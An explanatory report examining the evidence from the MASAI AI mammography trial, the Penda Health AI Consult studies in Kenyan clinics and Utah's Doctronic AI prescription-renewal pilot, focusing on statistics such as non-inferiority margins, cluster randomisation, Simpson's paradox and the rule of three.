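|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

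Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, or 29% more, with practically no extra false alarms. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The woman may go through surgery and radiotherapy for nothing, and neither she nor her doctor will ever know. The detection rate rises whether the extra cancers are dangerous or harmless, so a higher rate alone does not show that women benefited.

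Overdiagnosis is the greatest worry for in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 of them with AI and 45 without. The number of low-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not rise, and 12 of the extra 23 were high-grade. Most of the other additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The finding gives some support to that view, but a harmless invasive cancer would probably also be small and confined to the breast.

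Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers over the following two years. Unless the difference was due to chance, the other 65 cancers would have been found at a later screening, later still, or never. The next screening rounds should help show which, because fewer cancers should remain to be found in the AI group if AI mostly led to earlier detection. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), notes that none of the three MASAI reports included overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as endpoints.

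Overdiagnosis also affects the sensitivity figure. With AI, radiologists found 338 of 420 cancers at screening (the other 82 were the interval cancers), and any harmless ones among the 338 count as successes. In the extreme case where none of the 65 would ever have caused symptoms, leaving them out would give 273 out of 355, or 77%. That is still above the control group's 73.8%, but the gain would be about half as large.

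### What a non-inferiority result permits

Lång's team tested whether the new method was, at worst, only slightly less safe than two radiologists. With this non-inferiority design, the team did not need to prove that AI prevents interval cancers. The design suits a method that has some other advantage, in this case saving radiologists work.

The researchers had to decide in advance how large an increase in the interval cancer rate would be acceptable, so that they could not choose a margin to fit their results. The trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), set the margin at 20%, meaning the trial would succeed if the rate with AI was no more than 1.2 times the rate without it. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Whether nearly halving the reading workload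 justifies that increase is a value judgment.

They calculated that they needed about 100,000 women for at least an 80% chance of showing that the rate stayed within this margin. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, meaning the rate was 12% lower with AI. But interval cancers are rare and chance affects the count, so the 95% confidence interval matters more than the ratio itself. It ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which means the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

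The whole interval lies below 1.2, so the trial met its target and the AI method is non-inferior. Showing that it was better would have required the whole interval to lie below 1. In *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University announced the results as "Fewer missed cancer cases" and listed reductions of 16% in invasive interval cancers, 19% in large ones and 27% in aggressive subtypes. The counts did fall, but chance could easily explain the overall difference, and Gommers and colleagues report the subtypes only descriptively.

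Non-inferiority is a stronger finding than the absence of a significant difference. A trial with too few women would probably find no significant difference, but its confidence interval would be wide enough to cross the margin, so it would fail to show non-inferiority. MASAI passed narrowly. By the standard approximation, which reproduces the published confidence interval, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past the margin of 1.2. Those two cases would hardly have changed the evidence, so a health service should look at the confidence interval as well as whether the trial passed.

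The reduction in workload is much less uncertain. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group. However, the team counted only readings and did not measure whether an image with scores and marks took longer to read.

### Other readers and other machines

All the readings took place at one unit in Malmö, with one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. A less experienced radiologist reading alone might miss more cancers. The researchers did not collect data on ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether the method works equally well for different ethnic groups.

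Radiologists may also become less skilled as they get used to the software. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which the share that found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors had started using AI routinely. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop. But Lång and colleagues share the concern, and say that good results could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much.

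Lång told Lund University that getting started is easy because a hospital only has to connect the software to its existing systems, but a British test suggests that more work may be necessary. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google system on old mammograms from 115,973 women. The system found more cancers than the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. The researchers, many of them from Google, then ran it at 12 London sites without using its results in patients' care. In the first two weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

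The system was still good at telling cancers from normal images. The problem was the threshold for recall, which the team had set on images from 2016 and was using in 2023. Even after an adjustment, the rates were 6.7% and 10%. The type of machine can also matter. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested another AI system on images from three devices. Setting a separate threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third, but the AI alone still did worse than two radiologists who discussed difficult cases.

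This problem affects MASAI's method less, because a wrong threshold changes who gets a second reader rather than who gets recalled. The software's makers meant each score to cover about a tenth of examinations, but only 7% of the women in the safety check scored 10. Where the share is even lower, radiologists save more work, but more cancers may get only one reader.

### A newer version of the software

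The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, two years after the last woman joined the trial. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018, when they already knew which women had developed cancer.

| Share with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
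|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Cancers that later appeared as interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

Under MASAI's rules, the new version would have sent more of the cancers found at screening to two readers, with only slightly more work. It was no better for interval cancers, the trial's main measure. The percentage of interval cancers scoring 10 was nearly identical for the two versions, but 23 of the 200 rose to that score and 24 dropped below it. Eleven of the cancers found at screening also dropped below 10. An update can therefore improve the average result and still make it worse for some women.

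It is reasonable to expect version 2.1 to sort mammograms about as safely as version 1.7 did. But the Norwegian study can't show how radiologists would react to the new scores, and its images came from a different make of machine. Lång and colleagues are storing the MASAI mammograms so that they can run later versions on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. This would reveal cancers that a new version no longer flags, but not whether a radiologist reading alone would have caught them.

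Larsen and colleagues suspect that no software can find every interval cancer, because some leave nothing suspicious on the earlier mammogram. ScreenTrustMRI, another randomised trial, used AI to select women who might need an MRI scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the researchers invited women whose mammograms looked normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, then gave half of the volunteers the scan. In December 2026, Hall reported in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among those who had the scan. This use of AI is promising, but the trial tested the addition of a scan, so its result is not evidence that moving to single reading is safe.

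### Screening programmes elsewhere

Like MASAI, two studies without random assignment cited in the European position paper found higher detection with AI. Radiologists using it found 17% and 18% more cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past three-dimensional mammograms, which estimated that AI sorting could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That reduction is larger than MASAI's, but because the study used past mammograms, no radiologist in it worked with AI sorting.

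Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. Britain is running its own trial first. EDITH began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, at a cost of £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will cover 30 screening sites, and at least one radiologist will read every image, Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. The National Health Service will change its procedure only if reading with AI proves as safe and effective as the present method.

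EDITH should help show whether the Swedish result holds in a country that screens women every three years instead of at least every two. A longer gap gives a missed cancer more time to grow. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

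## Decision support in Kenyan clinics

Radiologists in the Swedish trial used AI to look for one disease in one kind of image, but staff in a Nairobi primary care clinic may see a baby with a fever and then a man with back pain. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has had three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks its officers' notes during the visit. Two studies have compared officers with and without the tool. In the first, doctors who read the records found fewer errors when officers had the tool. The second, a randomised trial, followed patients for two weeks and found no clear benefit to them.

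### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda introduced a first version in February 2024. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers had to click a button to get feedback and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's own staff checked 100 outputs and found none that were harmful. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, report that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from later that year and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, a sample of 100 would almost certainly have included some harmful advice, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. In 67 of the 115 cases, the harmful advice ended up in the officer's final notes.

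The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. It starts a check whenever an officer fills in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on to another field. The record system then sends everything written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also receives a summary of local guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

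A green tick means the model found no problems. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision, whereas the system that renews prescriptions in Utah acts without a clinician. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which an officer had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged that the patient's blood test also showed anaemia, and the officer added it to the diagnosis.

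Much of the design work concerned when to interrupt officers. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed that rule and kept red for problems such as missing vital signs. It added the green tick because officers who saw nothing on the screen were waiting in case an alert was coming.

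### Fewer errors in the records

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the paper's two groups add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped analyse the results.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits on a five-point scale. They did not know which officers had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main study period, from March. Its error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

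| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The physicians judged that about half of visits still involved a treatment error when the officer had AI Consult. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether the treatment contained an error only slightly more often than chance (0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would not favour either group, so it does not explain the reduction in errors, but it makes the absolute error rates doubtful.

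A bigger problem is that the physicians saw only what the officers had written. AI Consult prompts officers for more detail, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same care look better. GPT-4.1 also rated the visits, and its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may be because a language model had already been assessing the notes as officers wrote them.

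The study tested the software together with a campaign to get officers to act on its alerts. In the first month, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The rate was about the same for officers without it, for whom AI Consult ran in the background without showing alerts. Penda then appointed peer coaches, tracked each officer's unresolved alerts and told officers how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Treatment errors were 4.3% less common with the tool in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 12.7% less common after the campaign began. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might see little change.

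Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but about 60% never answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is also hard to judge care by what patients do next. Those whose medicines the physicians considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients may have been satisfied to leave with the medicine they wanted.

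### Why the trial randomised clinicians

The randomised trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the analysis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

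This is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers assign groups instead of individuals. Each cluster was one officer and that officer's patients. If the researchers had randomised patients, each officer would have had the tool for some patients and not others. But after repeated reminders from AI Consult to check children's breathing, an officer will probably check the next child without one. Patients in the control group would then benefit from the tool, and the trial would underestimate its effect. The first study found signs of such learning. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, but not among the others.

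Randomising officers has a statistical cost. Patients who see the same officer tend to have more similar results than patients who see different ones, so each additional patient of the same officer adds less information. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (no more similar than those of other officers' patients) to 1 (identical). Agweyu's team planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Even so, 9,000 patients would provide only as much information as 6,000 randomised individually.

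Some learning could still have spread between the groups, because officers in the same clinic talk to one another. One officer in the first study wrote that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Some officers in the control group may also have been using AI Consult until the week before the trial. Either would make the groups more alike and hide part of any benefit.

### Two answers from the same trial

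The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning to a clinic with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), from the trial's sponsor, the global health non-profit PATH, had described this follow-up before the trial. Two Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patients' groups, then judged each reported event.

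Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). Yet Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both accounts are accurate. The 23% comes from an odds ratio of 0.77, which is adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08.

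The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, treated 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group, while Pipeline treated 2% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. At Kawangware, 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer who had the tool. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that treated most of the AI group, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the AI group could have more failures even if the tool helps.

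The published table gives the number of patients at each clinic but not the number of failures, so the failure counts for each clinic below are invented. The patient numbers and the totals in the bottom row are real.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman (invented failures) | 27 of 401 (6.7%) | 58 of 1,088 (5.3%) |
| The other 15 clinics (invented failures) | 67 of 4,253 (1.6%) | 44 of 3,605 (1.2%) |
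| All clinics (real totals) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) |

In this example the tool cuts failures by a little over a fifth both at Zimmerman and at the other clinics. The AI group still has the higher overall rate because nearly a quarter of its patients came from Zimmerman, where failures were common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In the real trial the differences were probably spread over several clinics and many officers, so no single clinic had to be as extreme as Zimmerman is in this example.

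The trial's statistical model gives each clinic and each officer a separate baseline failure rate, then estimates the tool's effect on top of those baselines. So 0.77 is a better guide to the tool's effect than the raw rates, although the model cannot correct for differences it does not capture. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

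### What 196 treatment failures can show

The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08. Since it includes 1, the result is not statistically significant. When an event is this rare, odds are almost the same as risks, so the data are compatible with a range from 45% fewer treatment failures to 8% more. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

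The researchers had designed the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2% to 1%. The standard formula shows why a smaller effect is so much harder to detect:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. For a drop from 2% to 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 patients per group, or 3,500 after multiplying by the design effect of 1.5. For a drop from 2% to 1.5%, which is close to the trial's best estimate, it gives about 10,800 per group, or 16,000 with the design effect. Halving the difference cuts the last term to a quarter, so the trial has to be more than four times as large. At 90 patients per officer, the larger trial would need about 360 clinical officers, and Penda has little more than 100. Giving each officer more patients would help less than adding officers, because the design effect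 grows with m.

The trial was designed to test for a halving of treatment failures, and the interval excludes a reduction that large. The results do not distinguish a modest benefit from none.

Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still. There were 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group, and the confidence interval runs from 70% lower odds with AI to 94% higher. Detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen of PATH, a senior member of the team, told Michigan Public it would take about 139,000. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and effort.

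Independent reviewers found that the tool had caused none of the serious events. But when none of 4,693 patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,600, using the standard rule of dividing three by the number of patients. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would mean about 250 people. The claim in the paper's summary that AI assistance "was safe" is therefore stronger than the evidence allows, and Agweyu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety. Unlike the Swedish screening team, they had not set a non-inferiority margin in advance, so the upper limit of 1.08 does not establish non-inferiority, even though it is below the Swedish margin of 1.2.

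### Better notes and partly followed advice

The Kenyan physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes. These clear improvements in process measures agree with the first study. The same caution applies, because the physicians were reading notes, and the record system let officers copy AI Consult's suggestions into them.

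The researchers found little difference between the groups in the specific actions they counted. Among feverish patients, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group, and correct antibiotic use was about as common in both. Officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run. The researchers chose that comparison after the trial, and it leaves out the costs of setting up and maintaining the system.

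A study in Nigeria suggests that a language model can improve clinical notes more than it improves care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers in the city of Kano drafted a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. The doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no gain in detecting malaria, anaemia or urinary infections. Someone who reads only the notes can check whether a plan fits them, but not whether the health worker missed something. The Kano workers had less training than Penda's officers and used a different tool, so the result may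 not apply to Penda, but it is a good reason not to treat ratings of notes as ratings of care.

The physicians in the Kenyan trial also reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts.

| Judgment | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 3.1% |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 1.1% |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
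| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |

The physicians considered the officer's response justified in 28.4% of cases. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 23.2%, so the physicians must also have faulted at least half of the officers who followed it partly. But the physicians could see the AI's advice when they made these judgments, so automation bias could have affected them too.

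The review covers only the alerts that appeared, so it cannot show how many dangers AI Consult missed. The first study gives some idea, because physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last colour for the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. The colours are informative, but green does not rule out an error, and an officer who leaves a red alert unresolved may be right.

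### Why patients may not have done better

If most red alerts were sound, the tool may have failed because officers fully followed only a fifth of them. The trial gave officers no special incentives to act on the alerts, and the first study found much larger effects once Penda began coaching. Better training might therefore improve patients' health, but only where the advice is good, as the Kenyan physicians thought it was at Penda. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. The recommendations as a whole were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's tests and prescriptions as towards them, so following more of them would not have helped.

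Many patients would also have recovered whatever the officer did. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with illnesses that pass without treatment. The two Kenyan studies together support him. In the first, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet in the second, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. Even if the two groups of physicians had different standards, most of what they called errors evidently did no harm that showed within two weeks.

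Two weeks may be too short to see some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A 14-day count of treatment failures would probably miss most of the value of finding such a defect. Treating high blood pressure also prevents strokes years later, but longer follow-up seems unlikely to reveal a benefit there, because officers with the tool did not diagnose or treat more of it.

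The model may still have a small benefit. If the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, it costs about $8 for each failure avoided, which would be cheap. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest and call for larger trials. They add that Penda's care was already good by local standards, so the tool might help more at weaker clinics. That is plausible, but weaker clinics might also lack the computers, record system and coaching that Penda had. The trial used a 2025 release of GPT-4o. A newer model would probably give better advice, but treatment failures would still be rare and officers could still disregard the advice.

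After the first study, without waiting for the trial, Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, told Time that Penda probably would not want its clinicians to be completely without the tool. Mateen is now working to bring it to other countries. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, who took no part in the trial, called it important because it went beyond simulated tests. He expects the greatest gains from AI that helps more people get care at all, which the trial did not measure. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, is more cautious. In *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026), he warned against celebrating the first study too early. After the trial, he told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm and needs active oversight. In Kenya that oversight falls largely to the clinics that use AI Consult,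 because the national medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit.

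## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Unlike AI Consult, which only advised clinical officers in Nairobi, the AI system being tested in Utah will be allowed to renew prescriptions by itself once doctors have checked enough of its decisions. Doctronic, an American start-up with a free health chatbot and paid video visits with doctors, built the system for people who already take a drug for a long-term condition such as high blood pressure. The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. The results published in May 2026 come from a first phase in which a doctor approved every renewal. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes Utah as the first American state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, which is the aim of the pilot but not what the first phase tested.

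### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In return, the company accepts safeguards and reports to the office every month. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

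A patient first proves their identity through an outside service, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug's name and dose and checks that the patient's name matches. It then searches for more recent records in Surescripts, a prescription records network. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

Next, the system takes a medical history covering eight topics. It confirms the drug and dose, then asks what condition the drug is for, whether it still works and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, allergies, and symptoms.

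If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, labelled as coming from an AI. It has to pass the case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

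The agreement lists 192 drugs. It excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. Drugs with little potential for misuse can still be dangerous, and the original list included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A patient who wrongly stays on a blood thinner can bleed seriously, and one who runs out because of an unnecessary delay may have a stroke.

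Doctronic has to log every decision point so that reviewers can trace how the system reached its decision. Such a log is more useful if it records the evidence at each step and the probability the system gave its conclusion. If the system rated 1,000 renewals as 99% likely to be appropriate, reviewers should find about ten mistakes among them. Finding fifty would show it was overconfident. The agreement doesn't require the log to include probabilities. It also exempts the system from a state rule that telehealth providers must keep medical records and make them available to patients. This exemption could make a decision harder to challenge.

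### Three phases of review

In a phased release, a system gets more independence in steps, and each step depends on the results of the one before. The agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What Doctronic's doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

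Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10% of cases are reviewed in phase two. The signed agreement is more reliable, and it requires a review of every decision in that phase. The state has since amended the contract, but the changes listed in the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* don't include a switch to sampling. The 10% figure probably belongs to phase three.

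The state changed the process so that each group of medicines now moves from phase one to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement, because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets don't show whether the system can safely renew blood thinners. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase two.

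The agreement lists the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no required scores. A later agreement with another company, Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions, is stricter. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The first stage therefore allows at most four disagreements, but a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still have about a one in eight chance of passing it.

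### Evidence from urgent care

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, co-written by its two chief executives, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. When the state announced the pilot in January 2026, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim of a 99% match with doctors' treatment plans.

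Urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. In urgent care, the clinician has to diagnose and treat a new problem, such as a sore throat. A renewal requires checking whether an old treatment is still right after months in which the patient's kidney function, blood pressure or other medicines may have changed. A system could do well at urgent care and still fail to ask for an overdue blood test when renewing a prescription.

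The study also seems to have defined a match loosely. The diagnoses differed in 95 visits but the treatment plans differed in only four, so in at least 91 visits the plans counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed. This can be reasonable, since many infections need the same simple care, but it makes the 99.2% agreement on treatment plans weak evidence of good judgment about long-term drugs.

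### What 91% and 97% agreement mean

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

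The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests, assuming all the escalations were for clinical reasons. Fierce Healthcare reported that the real sample was small.

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| System escalated the case | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Concordance is the share of cases in which the system and a human reviewer reach the same decision. The 91% figure covers only the top row. Over all 1,000 requests, concordance was (655 + 193) ÷ 1,000, or 85%.

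Sensitivity matters more for safety than concordance. Doctors wanted something other than an immediate renewal in 258 cases, and the system escalated 193 of them, or 75%. In a later phase, the other 65 patients would have received their drugs without a doctor checking first. Concordance can be high even when a system misses such cases. If 95% of requests were unproblematic, a system that renewed everything would agree with doctors 95% of the time and catch none of the problems.

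A renewal could have been harmless even if a doctor wanted more information. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, lists risk ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" for the reported disagreements. The 87 unnecessary escalations made patients wait for a doctor. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. Doctors would then probably question more of them, and results from the cautious version would no longer describe the system in use.

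The reported 97% agreement comes from adding a second doctor. When the first doctor questioned a renewal, a second one reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one of them approved. The calculation is:

share approved by either doctor = a + (1 − a) × b

Here a is the share that the first doctor approved, and b is the share of the remaining cases that the second doctor approved. With a at 0.91 and b at about 0.67, the result is 0.97. Since b can't be negative, the second review can raise the figure but can't lower it. The second doctor had no chance to object to the 655 renewals that the first had approved. If both doctors had decided by tossing a coin, the first would have approved 50% and the result would have been 75%.

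The second opinions still suggest that some of the first doctor's objections reflected ordinary differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the system. In slides for its medical board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. A fair test of this would require two doctors to independently judge the same random sample of cases, including those nobody had disputed. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office now expects companies to publish a measured rate of disagreement between humans next to the rate for the AI.

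The reviewers in the five-month results were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company needs good results to reach the next phase. Like the academic physicians in the Nigerian study, they had only written information, which the AI had gathered. They were also checking a recommendation rather than making their own from scratch, and the American College of Physicians (2026) warned Utah's medical board about automation bias. The college argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and asked for independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems. Comparing the AI with outside doctors would be a better test, especially if they had the patient's full records and did not know what the AI had recommended.

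### The rule of three

In its status page, the office reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Dividing three by the number of cases, as for the Kenyan trial, gives the highest rate of harm that such a record leaves possible. The reason is that if serious harm follows a share p of renewals, the chance of seeing none in n renewals is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

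| Cases without serious harm | Highest rate still compatible | Serious harms in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

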